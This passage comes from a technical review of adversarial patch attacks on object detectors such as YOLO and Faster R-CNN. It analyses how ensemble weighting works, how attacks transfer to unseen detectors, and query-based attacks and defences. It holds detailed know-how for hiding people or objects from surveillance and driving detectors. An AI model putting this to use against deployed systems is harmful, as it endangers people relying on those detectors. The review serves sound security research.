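Taking the signs separately already largely balances the two detectors, whatever the weights, because a larger gradient doesn't give either detector more influence over the update. In the example above, the signs for the first colour value cancel, so it does not change, while the second moves by two steps. The drawback is that when the signs cancel, a pixel stays the same even if changing it would help a lot against one detector and do almost no harm against the other.

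Balancing made very little difference in Huang and colleagues' ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. One would expect this if the weights were nearly always 1. The result does not show that balancing is useless in general.

### Later ways to set the weights

The clearest evidence that balancing can matter comes from Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. They attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together using each detector's training loss, and found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large. They weight each of $N$ detectors in inverse proportion to its loss:

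$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each detector contributes 30.5 to the total. The goal of the attack was to make the detector relabel one chosen object as something not in the picture. The attack could change every pixel, but only by a limited amount. The table gives the success rates on the two detectors used to build the attack.

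| Largest change allowed | Faster R-CNN, unweighted | Faster R-CNN, balanced | YOLOv3, unweighted | YOLOv3, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels | 27.9% | 71.1% | 91.5% | 85.7% |
| 20 levels | 40.1% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| 30 levels | 43.4% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

Balancing more than doubled success on Faster R-CNN at 10 levels and lowered it by only 5.8 points on YOLOv3. It mattered less when Cai and colleagues attacked segmentation networks, which label every pixel and whose losses have similar sizes. Bao's losses are confidences and probabilities between 0 and 1, so in the first phase they were probably much closer in scale than the detector training losses that Cai and colleagues balanced. This may be why Bao managed without weights.

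Tan and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. They trained a single patch to hide people in many photographs from both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and tried five fixed pairs of weights. They do not say which weight belongs to which detector, but the results show it. The table gives average precision for people, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Weight on Faster R-CNN | Weight on YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
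|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | No patch | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.3% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 47.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 54.8% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| Adjusted during training | Adjusted during training | 47.1% | 45.1% |

With equal weights, the patch did little better against YOLOv3 than a patch of random noise, which left average precision at 86.0%. It looked much like a patch trained on Faster R-CNN alone. The patch worked well on YOLOv3 only when that detector had 95% of the weight, and by then it had lost much of its effect on Faster R-CNN.

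Faster R-CNN may have dominated here because the loss sums the scores of many boxes, and Faster R-CNN proposes far more of them. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the training losses favoured YOLOv3. Which detector dominates depends on how the losses are built, so an attacker cannot assume it will be a particular one.

The last row of the table comes from Tan and colleagues' own method, which treats the weights as an opponent of the patch:

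$$\min_p\;\max_w\;\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iL_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|w-\frac{1}{K}\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $K$ is the number of detectors, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The method alternates between changing the patch to lower the total and changing the weights to raise it, which moves weight to the detector with the larger loss. The second term pulls the weights towards equality. If $\gamma$ is zero, the attack concentrates on the detector with the largest loss, and if $\gamma$ is very large, it uses a plain average of the losses. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

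The resulting patch was slightly stronger on Faster R-CNN than one trained on that detector alone, which left average precision at 51.0%. A plain average already worked fairly well for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are more similar to each other. Adjusting the weights lowered average precision further, from 15.6% to 13.2% on YOLOv2 and from 36.3% to 29.2% on YOLOv3.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, adjust the weights in the other direction. Their attack, AdvAD, trains a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and updates each weight by

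$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{total}}{\partial\alpha_m}$$

before rescaling the weights. In a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to a detector's weight is simply its loss, so the detector with the larger loss loses weight. The stated aim is to stop detectors with large losses from taking over.

Suppose the losses are 0.6 on Faster R-CNN and 0.2 on YOLO, and both weights start at 0.5. One update of AdvAD with $\eta=0.1$ lowers Faster R-CNN's share of the total weight from 50% to 48%. One update of Tan and colleagues' method with a step of 0.5 raises it from 50% to 60%. Cai and colleagues' formula sets it to 25%.

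Whether the larger loss should get more or less weight depends on why it is larger. If both losses measure confidence on the same scale, the larger one belongs to the detector that still detects the object, and it needs more weight. If the losses have different natural scales, as training losses do, the larger one may not indicate which detector is harder to fool, and reducing its weight is sensible. AdvAD's rule is risky in the first case because it shifts effort away from the detector that still detects the object.

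The weighting rule had little effect in AdvAD's ablation, although Zhu and colleagues call it important. Removing it raised mAP under attack from 23.61% to 23.90% on YOLOv5 and from 29.27% to 29.66% on Faster R-CNN. Removing the term that keeps the patch smooth raised mAP on Faster R-CNN by 8.5 points, over 20 times as much.

### When the detectors pull in different directions

Weights can correct a difference in size between two gradients, but they cannot make the gradients agree. A common measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

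$$S(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of two detectors for the same image. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In the earlier example with two colour values, it is about −0.18, and multiplying either gradient by any positive weight leaves it unchanged.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses this measure to choose an ensemble. It starts with the two least similar detectors and adds others by comparing them with those already chosen. The hope is that a patch that fools very different detectors will also fool new ones, but using such different detectors makes the patch harder to train.

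Adding detectors has a similar drawback. As Cai and colleagues increased their ensemble from two detectors to five, success on YOLOv3 fell from 96.9% to 91.8%, although success on Faster R-CNN rose from 86.0% to 89.7%. They also tuned the weights in these runs using feedback from the detector under attack. *AdROD* (2026), which defends self-driving cars by generating many versions of a detector, argues that a patch is harder to optimise when it has to hide an object from more of them.

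*AdROD* also tried to even out the object's scores across the ensemble directly, by adding a penalty on their variance to the loss. The penalty did not make the attack stronger against the defence, and a large one weakened the patch's basic ability to hide objects. One likely reason is that variance also falls when low scores rise. If one detector gives the object a score of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, raising the second score to 0.6 removes the penalty, but both detectors then detect the object.

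## Transfer to detectors the attacker has not seen

In the contest, the two hidden detectors were worth as many points as the two that entrants could inspect. Entrants had no gradients for the hidden pair, so they relied on colours optimised against YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN to work on those detectors too. Bao's crosses had a fairly small effect on the hidden detectors, and later tests suggest that this is normal for thin patches.

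### Why a perturbation might transfer

Suppose an attacker builds a perturbation on a surrogate detector $a$ and hopes that it will fool a hidden detector $b$. Each update moves every colour value in the mask by $\alpha$, in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss. If the step is small, the hidden detector's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_b\approx-\alpha\sum_i g_{b,i}\;\text{sign}(g_{a,i})$$

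where $g_{a,i}$ and $g_{b,i}$ are the two detectors' gradients for colour value $i$. Changes help against the hidden detector where the two gradients have the same sign, and backfire where the signs differ.

Suppose the hidden detector's gradients for three colour values have sizes 0.010, 0.004 and 0.003, and the surrogate agrees with it only on the sign of the first. The hidden loss then falls by $0.003\alpha$. An attacker with the hidden detector's weights would have lowered it by $0.017\alpha$, so about 18% of the effect transfers. If the two gradients were unrelated, the gains and losses would cancel on average and nothing would transfer.

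Gradients should agree more often if the detectors rely on the same image features. Many detectors learn from the same COCO photographs, and many start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Two detectors that use ResNet-50 may even start from identical weights. Objects also have features that any detector might find useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the outline is one of these, which would explain why masks that follow it transfer well.

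A similar backbone is not enough, however. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR that differ mainly in their ResNet backbones. They could change every pixel slightly, and measured transfer by the ratio

$$TR_{m,n}=\frac{AP^m_{clean}-AP^m_{adv(n)}}{AP^n_{clean}-AP^n_{adv(n)}}$$

where $n$ is the surrogate, $m$ is the detector under test and $adv(n)$ stands for images altered to fool $n$. If an attack lowers the surrogate's average precision by 40 points and the other detector's by 8, the ratio is 0.2. The perturbations transferred well between versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN, although DETR also takes its features from a convolutional backbone. The later parts of a detector, which turn features into boxes, must therefore matter too.

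Thin lines may also transfer less well. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which smooth perturbations transferred better than finely detailed ones, which tend to fit the peculiarities of one network. A sparse patch consists largely of sharp edges. If an unseen detector resizes the image differently from the surrogates, it also blends the colours of a thin line with neighbouring pixels in a way that the patch was not optimised for.

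Using a one-stage and a two-stage surrogate together should reduce the first problem. A pattern that only lowers YOLOv4's objectness score may leave the class probabilities in Faster R-CNN's second stage high, so optimising against both detectors favours patterns that target features they share. A third detector is more likely to use those features too.

A joint attack can succeed without finding a weakness that the surrogates share. A cross of 1,041 pixels has 3,123 colour values, and the attack could use some of them against YOLOv4 and others against Faster R-CNN. The resulting patch would fool both surrogates but be no more likely to fool a third detector. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether mixing surrogates helps, and the contest papers provide only part of the evidence.

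### Bao's score on the hidden detectors

Bao reports evasion scores of 1,610.03 on YOLOv4, 1,174.21 on Faster R-CNN and 355.69 on the two hidden detectors. The maximum is just under 2,000 per detector. Bao does not say whether 355.69 is the sum of the two hidden detectors' scores or their average.

Every detector receives the same altered image, so the pixel part of the score is the same for all of them. Bao's score on YOLOv4 implies that the first bracket of the formula averaged between 1.61 and 2. Dividing the hidden score per image by these two numbers therefore gives a rough range for how many boxes disappeared.

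| | If 355.69 is a sum | If it is an average |
|---|---|---|
| Score per hidden detector | 178 | 356 |
| Share of the maximum | 9% | 18% |
| Boxes removed, roughly | 9–11% | 18–22% |
| Compared with the YOLOv4 score | 11% | 22% |
| Compared with the Faster R-CNN score | 15% | 30% |

The contest ranking is weak evidence that Bao's 355.69 is an average rather than a sum. Zhao and colleagues finished seventh, behind Bao, with 3,071 points on the white-box detectors alone. If 355.69 is a sum, Bao's total was about 3,140, so Zhao and colleagues earned at most 69 points from both hidden detectors, which would be very little for a team that used a third detector to help choose its locations. If it is an average, Bao's total was about 3,496, and they could have earned up to 425. However, the published scores may not come from the entries that the organisers ranked.

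Bao describes the result as "considerable transferability", and the abstract calls it "great". Even on the more favourable reading, the unseen detectors still drew about four fifths of their boxes. The crosses clearly had some effect, but an attacker could not have relied on them to hide a particular object. However, the attack used no technique designed to improve transfer, and its budget was tiny.

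Bao also attributes the transfer to attacking two detectors together, but never ran the attack with only one surrogate. The crosses might have scored just as well on the hidden detectors if Bao had built them using Faster R-CNN alone.

The lack of a plain-coloured control matters here too, because almost any mark might remove a box just above the confidence threshold. In tests by Huang, Ren and colleagues, white, grey or randomly coloured clothing made YOLOv2 miss 13–17% of people and Faster R-CNN about 6%. The clothing covered far more of each person than a thin cross would, so plain crosses would probably remove fewer boxes. Still, such effects can add little to a score that is only 9% of the maximum.

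### What the second surrogate added for the winners

Liu and colleagues ran their attack with one surrogate at a time, but they report only totals over all four detectors. The totals were just over 2,500 with YOLOv4 as the surrogate, just over 2,600 with Faster R-CNN and just over 3,560 with both.

An attack can score at most 2,000 points on a single detector, so the attack built on YOLOv4 must have scored at least 500 on the other three. By the same reasoning, the attack built on Faster R-CNN scored at least 600 on the other detectors.

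The true figures were probably higher, because no attack scores the full 2,000. Under the contest's region rule, the later attack RPAttack scored 1,627 on YOLOv4 and 1,522 on Faster R-CNN. If the winners did about as well on their own surrogate, they earned about 870 points on the other detectors when the surrogate was YOLOv4 and 1,080 when it was Faster R-CNN. That is about 290 and 360 points per unseen detector, the same order of magnitude as Bao's result. An attack that had to fool only one surrogate might have scored higher on it, in which case less of the total came from transfer.

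The attack built on Faster R-CNN had the higher total even though Faster R-CNN is the harder of the two detectors to fool, which suggests that this attack's perturbations transferred better. But Tan and colleagues' T-shirt patches suggest the opposite, since the one that resembled a Faster R-CNN patch hardly affected YOLOv3.

Adding the second surrogate raised the winners' total by about 1,000 points, but this does not show that it improved transfer to the hidden detectors. When the attack used only YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN was an unseen detector. Adding it to the ensemble gave the attack access to its gradients, which should have raised the score on that detector enormously. For example, these figures would match the published totals:

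| Surrogates | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | Both hidden detectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 1,700 | 400 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Both | 1,660 | 1,500 | 400 | 3,560 |

In this invented case, the whole gain comes from the detector that joined the ensemble. The real scores could also include a large gain on the two hidden detectors. Separate scores for each detector would have shown whether they do.

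### Tuning an attack for detectors it cannot query

The winners' last step tried to raise the hidden scores by adjusting how many pixels each image received. It used the image's combined score on the two white-box detectors, which can reach almost 4:

| White-box score | Pixels selected by gradient | Longest connecting line |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3.3 | 10 | 100 pixels |
| 3 to 3.3 | 20 | 150 pixels |
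| Below 3 | 35 | 500 pixels |

The attack therefore changes more pixels in images where the white-box detectors were hard to fool. Liu and colleagues explain that an image with few changed pixels is difficult to attack on the hidden detectors. The rule gives such images fewer pixels, although this explanation alone seems to be a reason to give them more.

The scoring formula gives a better justification. Suppose that changing 500 pixels in an easy image removes every box from both white-box detectors and 10% of the boxes from each hidden one. The total score is $1.9\times(1+1+0.1+0.1)=4.18$. Changing another 500 pixels would lower the first factor to 1.8, so those pixels would have to remove about another 6% of the boxes from each hidden detector to keep the same score.

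In a hard image, 500 pixels might remove 70% of the boxes from YOLOv4, 50% from Faster R-CNN and 5% from each hidden detector, for a score of 2.47. The extra pixels would keep the score at 2.47 if they removed another 7% of the boxes from any one of the four detectors, including YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, where the attack has gradients to guide it. Extra pixels are therefore much more worthwhile in the hard image, whatever their effect on the hidden detectors.

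The tuning added about 200 points, or 6%. Some or all of that gain may have come from the white-box detectors, since more pixels on hard images could also help against them. The paper gives only the total and does not explain how the team chose the cut-offs.

### Thin patches on fifteen unseen detectors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues provide much better evidence about thin patches, because they name their unseen detectors and report a separate result for each. They attacked one object in each of 1,000 COCO images, using two ensembles. The first contained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and SSD512, and the second contained three newer detectors: Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, YOLOX and DETR. The patches covered around 15% of the object's area, three times the limit in the team's white-box tests on COCO.

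Without an attack, the 15 unseen detectors found 94.5% of the objects on average. The table shows by how many percentage points each shape reduced that average.

| Shape | Older surrogates | Newer surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Four squares | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Small grid | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 × 2 grid | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Fixed outline | 22.26 | 12.41 |

The shapes rank in the same order with both ensembles. The grid, the shape closest to Bao's cross, did about four times as much damage as a single square of equal area. Thin, widely spread lines therefore keep their advantage against unseen detectors. But the detectors still found about 80% of objects under the grid and 72% under the outline.

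The averages hide large differences between detectors. This table gives the percentage of objects that some of them still found.

| Unseen detector | No attack | 2 × 2 grid, older surrogates | Outline, older surrogates | Outline, newer surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 90.1 | 66.7 | 52.8 | 71.5 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 94.2 | 73.5 | 55.9 | 81.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.7 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 85.7 |
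| DAB-DETR | 96.5 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
| CornerNet | 96.5 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| PointRend | 97.5 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| DetectoRS | 98.6 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, ended with the lowest detection rate, while Dynamic R-CNN had the largest fall, of 38.3 points. DetectoRS lost only 4.2 points. Even an excellent attack would have scored poorly on the contest's hidden detectors if they resembled DetectoRS, so Bao's low score would be stronger evidence against the crosses if those detectors were more like RetinaNet.

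Dynamic R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are similar in design to Faster R-CNN, one of the older surrogates, so their large losses fit the idea that similar detectors share weaknesses. PointRend fits this idea less well. It finds boxes in much the same way as Mask R-CNN, though it draws finer object outlines, but it lost only 9.6 points compared with Mask R-CNN's 32. Differences in training or starting weights may matter as much as the general design.

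When the mask followed the outline, patches made with the older ensemble transferred better to all 15 detectors than patches made with the newer one. The lead was largest on detectors related to Faster R-CNN and only about 3 points on DAB-DETR. Even that small lead is surprising, because the newer ensemble included DETR, from which DAB-DETR descends. One possible reason is that the newer surrogates are harder to fool, so the patches made with them were less effective even before transfer.

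Both ensembles mixed one-stage and two-stage detectors, and the team did not test single surrogates. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of surrogates matters a great deal, but it cannot isolate the benefit of mixing detector types. It is also evidence that a more varied ensemble does not always transfer better.

### Ordinary patches on recent detectors

Several studies from 2026 use compact patches or printed clothing to test transfer to newer detectors. Both cover far more of the object than a thin cross does, so their success rates do not predict how a cross would perform. The studies are more useful for showing which detectors share weaknesses.

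Huang, Ren and colleagues designed a pattern for use against surveillance cameras mounted above the street. It covers about 85% of a person's body. They trained it on one detector at a time and tested it on the others, using computer-generated images of people. The table shows how often the unseen detector failed to find the person.

| Trained on | Tested on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
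| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74.10–74.67% |
| YOLO versions | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |

Transfer was best within the YOLO family and worst from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, where the optimised pattern did no better than plain grey clothing in the weakest results. The team attributes the failures to differences in how the detectors produce boxes and how they were trained, but did not test this explanation.

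A simpler explanation for the asymmetry between YOLO and Deformable DETR may be that YOLO detectors are easier to fool in general. A pattern strong enough to defeat Deformable DETR would then often defeat YOLO detectors too, but not the reverse. This would make a detector that is harder to fool the better surrogate, which is consistent with the winners' higher total with Faster R-CNN.

The paper reports conflicting success rates on Faster R-CNN. In the table, patterns trained on YOLO models reach at most 29.90%, but a separate comparison gives 79.24% for a pattern trained on YOLOv2. The paper does not explain the difference, so its figures for Faster R-CNN may be unreliable.

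The pattern trained on YOLOv2 did not transfer well to every detector in the YOLO family. It lowered recall, the share of people found, to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, but YOLOv12n, whose backbone uses attention, still found 92.38% of people.

TriPatch, the attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, seems to transfer much better. On a set of pedestrian photographs, patches trained on seven YOLO versions lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 100% to between 32% and 44%. A patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself lowered it to 28.40%, so training on a different detector weakened the attack relatively little. The gap was wider on COCO, where mAP fell to 14–24% with the YOLO patches and 8.31% with the Faster R-CNN patch.

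These figures depend on which axis of the results table lists the detectors under attack, and the table's headings conflict with the accompanying text on this. The text's version is more plausible, because under the other reading a patch trained on YOLOv2 would reduce Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.15%, while a patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself would reduce it only to 28.40%.

TriPatch's success is probably due in part to the use of mAP as the measure, because its loss pushes bounding boxes off the person, which lowers mAP without necessarily hiding the person from the detector.

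In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) used a placement closer to Bao's. They trained square patches on YOLOv10, centred them on the bounding boxes around people and tested them on 21 models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the box, so a 200 × 150 pixel box would have a 75 × 75 patch. That is 5,625 pixels, more than the contest allowed for an entire image.

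To study what happens when attacker and defender take turns, researchers trained a patch on an ordinary YOLOv10, retrained the detector on images containing that patch, and then trained a second patch to fool the retrained detector. On the 21 ordinary models, the second patch did clearly more damage on average than the first. When a surrogate already resists the easiest patterns, training against it may produce patterns that fool more detectors.

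In the version of the experiment where each new detector trained only against the latest patches, patches from later rounds transferred less well than those from the second round. The team suggests that repeated retraining makes the surrogate's internal activations less like those of ordinary detectors. If so, a good surrogate has to be hard to fool while keeping its activations similar enough to theirs. All the models tested were YOLO detectors trained on COCO, so the experiment did not test transfer to Faster R-CNN or DETR.

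### Attacks that query the hidden detector

An attacker who can submit images to the hidden detector and see its output does not need transfer. PatchBandit, the attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, uses the detector's confidence scores to estimate which changes would help. Once it has chosen a position, it works as follows:

1. Make $M$ copies of the current patch and add different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to each.
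2. Paste each copy into the image and record how far the detector's confidence in the original object falls.
3. Rescale these falls to an average of zero. Call the results $r_i$.
4. Move the patch $\theta$ towards the noise that worked best:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}r_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The update moves the patch towards noise that lowered confidence more than average, for which $r_i$ is positive, and away from noise that was less successful. If progress stalls, PatchBandit enlarges the patch and continues.

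The success rates given earlier, from 59.1% on YOLOS to 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, are far higher than those of thin patches transferred between detectors. However, most of the patches on YOLOv5 and YOLOS would have broken the contest's rules. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image on both, compared with 0.92% on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5, patches 80 pixels wide, which cover 3.7% of the image, were enough for only about half of the images.

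Faster R-CNN was the easiest of the three detectors to attack, but the contest teams found it harder than YOLOv4. This may be because PatchBandit only has to suppress one class, while the contest rewarded removing every box. The number of queries is uncertain, because one table gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and another gives 49 for what appears to be the same configuration.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested query attacks that could change only 0.5% of the pixels, a quarter of what the contest allowed. Sparse-RS removed YOLOv11's only detection in 76.9% of images and added a false detection in 88.2%, but changed the label in only 5.6%, so hiding an object was much easier than changing its label.

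The team's sparse attack searches only the small set of pixels that is enough for the detection. It succeeded on 58.2% of images after an average of 133 queries, compared with 432 for Sparse-RS. But finding those pixels also takes queries, and with these included, the attack needed roughly five times as many as Sparse-RS. The extra queries are worthwhile only if the attacker reuses the pixels for several attacks on the same image.

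All of these attacks rely on confidence scores. An attacker who sees only boxes and labels can tell whether an object has disappeared, but not whether a failed attempt came close. Two of the team's methods for this setting removed 28.4% and 32.7% of YOLOv11's detections. These methods limited how visible the change was rather than how many pixels it touched, so the drop from 76.9% does not isolate the effect of losing confidence scores.

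RT-DETR, a transformer detector, resisted the team's attacks best. The simple blur and noise changes described earlier removed 7.8% of YOLOv11's detections when applied inside the box, but only 0.10% of RT-DETR's. An attacker who can query a detector doesn't have to guess how it differs from a surrogate, but a robust detector can still be hard to fool.

Query attacks also have to repeat their search for every image. At an average of 432 queries per image, attacking the contest's 1,000 images would take 432,000 queries per detector, and those images often contain several objects, which makes the search harder. A transferred perturbation needs no queries. Cai and colleagues' ensemble attack is a compromise that builds perturbations on surrogates and uses a few queries to adjust each surrogate's weight.

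## Defences, and the difference between an image file and a camera

In the contest, unprotected detectors received each altered image exactly as the attacker had saved it. A real system might filter the image first, use a detector trained to resist attacks, or receive the perturbation only through a camera.

### Filters, compression and a changed training loss

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested four general defences on Faster R-CNN, using their COCO pictures of people. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours of a similar colour. JPEG compression discards fine detail. The fourth defence leaves the image unchanged and trains the detector with the Probabilistically Compact (PC) loss, which widens the gaps between class probabilities. The team trained new detectors for the JPEG and PC loss tests.

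The table gives the percentage of people the detector still found. The strips are bands placed using the same body-part model as the outline.

| Pattern | No defence | Gaussian | Bilateral | JPEG | PC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| One square | 85.0 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Four squares | 76.4 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| Small grid | 46.9 | 46.3 | 38.6 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
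| 2 × 2 grid | 28.3 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Strips | 16.8 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 27.4 | 42.8 |
| Fixed outline | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 28.5 |
| C&W | 13.1 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| PGD$_0$ | 8.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Sampled outline | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 15.7 |

The filters gave no protection against the 2 × 2 grid, and the bilateral filter made it slightly more effective. The filters worked better against PGD$_0$, which scatters its pixels. JPEG compression and PC loss helped against every thin pattern. PC loss raised the share of people detected from 28.3% to 45.1% under the grid and from 9.7% to 28.5% under the outline.

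The Gaussian filter did surprisingly little. If its setting of 4 is a standard deviation in pixels, the filter reduces the contrast at the middle of a 2-pixel line to about 20% of the original. The attack probably still worked because the attacker knew about the filter and optimised the colours with it in place.

This is harder with JPEG compression, because its rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore runs the detector on the compressed image but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of the compression. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, in 2018.

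Letting the attacker adapt to the defence makes the test more realistic. Otherwise a defence could look strong only because it disrupts the attack's gradient, and an attacker who knew about it could still get through. *DetectorGuard* (2021) points out that the first two patch defences for image classifiers, digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing, had this weakness.

The table therefore provides little evidence about Bao's crosses, which Bao optimised without accounting for any filter and which may be more fragile. Liao and colleagues' sparse attack on CenterNet, which also made no allowance for compression, became much weaker when they saved the images as JPEG files.

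A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window, might suit thin lines better than either filter in the table. In a 7 × 7 window centred on a 3-pixel line, the line fills 21 of the 49 pixels, so the middle value always lies within the range of the background. The cross fills most of the window only near the crossing point. An attacker who knew this could draw lines 4 pixels thick to fill most of the window, but this would take a third more pixels. None of the papers covered here tests this defence on a cross or grid.

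Zhang, Zhu and colleagues left out adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images, because they did not consider it a fair way to compare attacks. *IPG* (2025) warns that this training may protect a detector only against the patch shapes and positions it has seen. A detector trained on squares might therefore still be vulnerable to crosses, but this too is untested.

### Defences that look for a patch

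Other defences try to find the patch and erase it, and *DisPatch* (2025) describes several. One trains a network to mark the patch, completes the marked shape and removes it. Another looks for areas of unusually high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and fills them in with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images. A third uses a general segmentation model to find areas that do not fit their surroundings.

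A thin cross could cause problems for the first two defences. If the completion step expanded the cross to its bounding rectangle, the defence would erase the whole object. An entropy detector might miss the cross because it fills so little of any window. A line 3 pixels wide fills 6% of a 50 × 50 window, while a 32 × 32 square fills 41%.

A defence that found the exact pixels, however, could easily repair the image. The 1,041-pixel cross from the earlier example covers only 3.5% of its 200 × 150 box, so nearly all of the object remains visible. The cross is also not designed to look natural. According to *AutoDetect* (2025), some methods of locating patches work well on early, noise-like patches but struggle with natural-looking ones.

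*DisPatch* regenerates the image with a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise, and then corrects the result. It does not search for a patch first, so in principle the patch's shape matters less.

Two studies from 2026 show how much patch detection depends on the kind of patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to tell clean images from images containing one of ten ready-made patches. With features from the VGG16 network, their two best-documented classifiers were at least 97% accurate on COCO images when trained and tested on the same patch. For patches not seen in training, features from a vision transformer worked better. The ten patches did not include crosses or grids.

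Huang, Ren and colleagues ran NAPGuard, a patch detector, on 525 real photographs for each of several printed patterns. It flagged two recent patterns, T-SEA in 378 photographs and AdvReal in 352, but flagged their own pattern, AdvSerial, in only one. They attribute this to AdvSerial's smooth joins, since NAPGuard detects sharp, fine-grained artefacts. By that reasoning, it should easily detect a cross, which consists mostly of sharp edges, but nobody seems to have tested this.

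### Certified defences and the shape of a cross

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can hide certain objects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* notes that such proofs require strict assumptions, including limits on the size and number of patches. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, assume a single patch, but their defence does not need to know its size, shape or position:

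1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. At each line, black out everything on one side and run an ordinary detector on the rest. Then do the same for the other side. This takes 120 masked images in all.
3. Run the detector on the unmasked image too.
4. Discard boxes from the masked images that mostly repeat a box from the unmasked one, and merge the remaining duplicates.

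If a mask covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the attacker cannot influence that detection. Certified recall is the share of real objects for which the proof succeeds. With the detector YOLOR set to find 80% of objects in clean PascalVOC images, certified recall was 58.9% against a square patch covering 1% of the image and kept well away from the object, and 18.0% when the patch could lie on the object.

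Like Bao, Xiang and colleagues identify the object's centre as the attacker's best position, but for a different reason. A central patch leaves the least of the object visible on either side of it, whichever half the defence blacks out.

A centred cross breaks ObjectSeeker even though it counts as one patch. In a 500 × 500 image, the dividing lines are about 17 pixels apart. With a 32 × 32 square in the middle of a 200 × 150 box, the best vertical mask leaves between 67 and 84 of the box's 200 columns visible. A cross that spans the box changes about as many pixels, but any mask that covers all of it also covers the entire object, so ObjectSeeker has no view of the object without the patch.

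Xiang and colleagues tested thin shapes, but only single rectangles. Certified recall against a rectangle on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% as its proportions went from 16:1 to 1:16. A mask can cover a horizontal bar and still leave the part of the object above it visible, but a cross prevents this because it extends both horizontally and vertically.

To defend against two patches, Xiang and colleagues combine masks in pairs. On 200 PascalVOC images, this gave a certified recall of 5.1% against two squares that each covered 0.5% of the image and could lie on the object.

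Pairs of masks would also help against a single cross. One could cover the vertical line and everything to its left, and the other the horizontal line and everything below it. A clean quarter of the object would remain, though the detector might not recognise it.

If other objects have crosses too, the defence may need four masks to isolate one clean quarter. With 30 lines each way, there are about 246,000 possible rectangular windows to check, compared with 120 masked images in the original design. The contest's limit of ten regions therefore allows attacks far beyond what ObjectSeeker was built for. Even so, the lack of a proof does not mean an attack would succeed, and nobody appears to have tested these crosses against ObjectSeeker.

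### What a camera does to a thin line

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which require access to every pixel, from physical ones, which an attacker can print as a sticker or poster. Bao's attack changes few pixels, but it edits each image separately and needs exact control over the values it changes. An attacker who prints the patch loses that control at several points.

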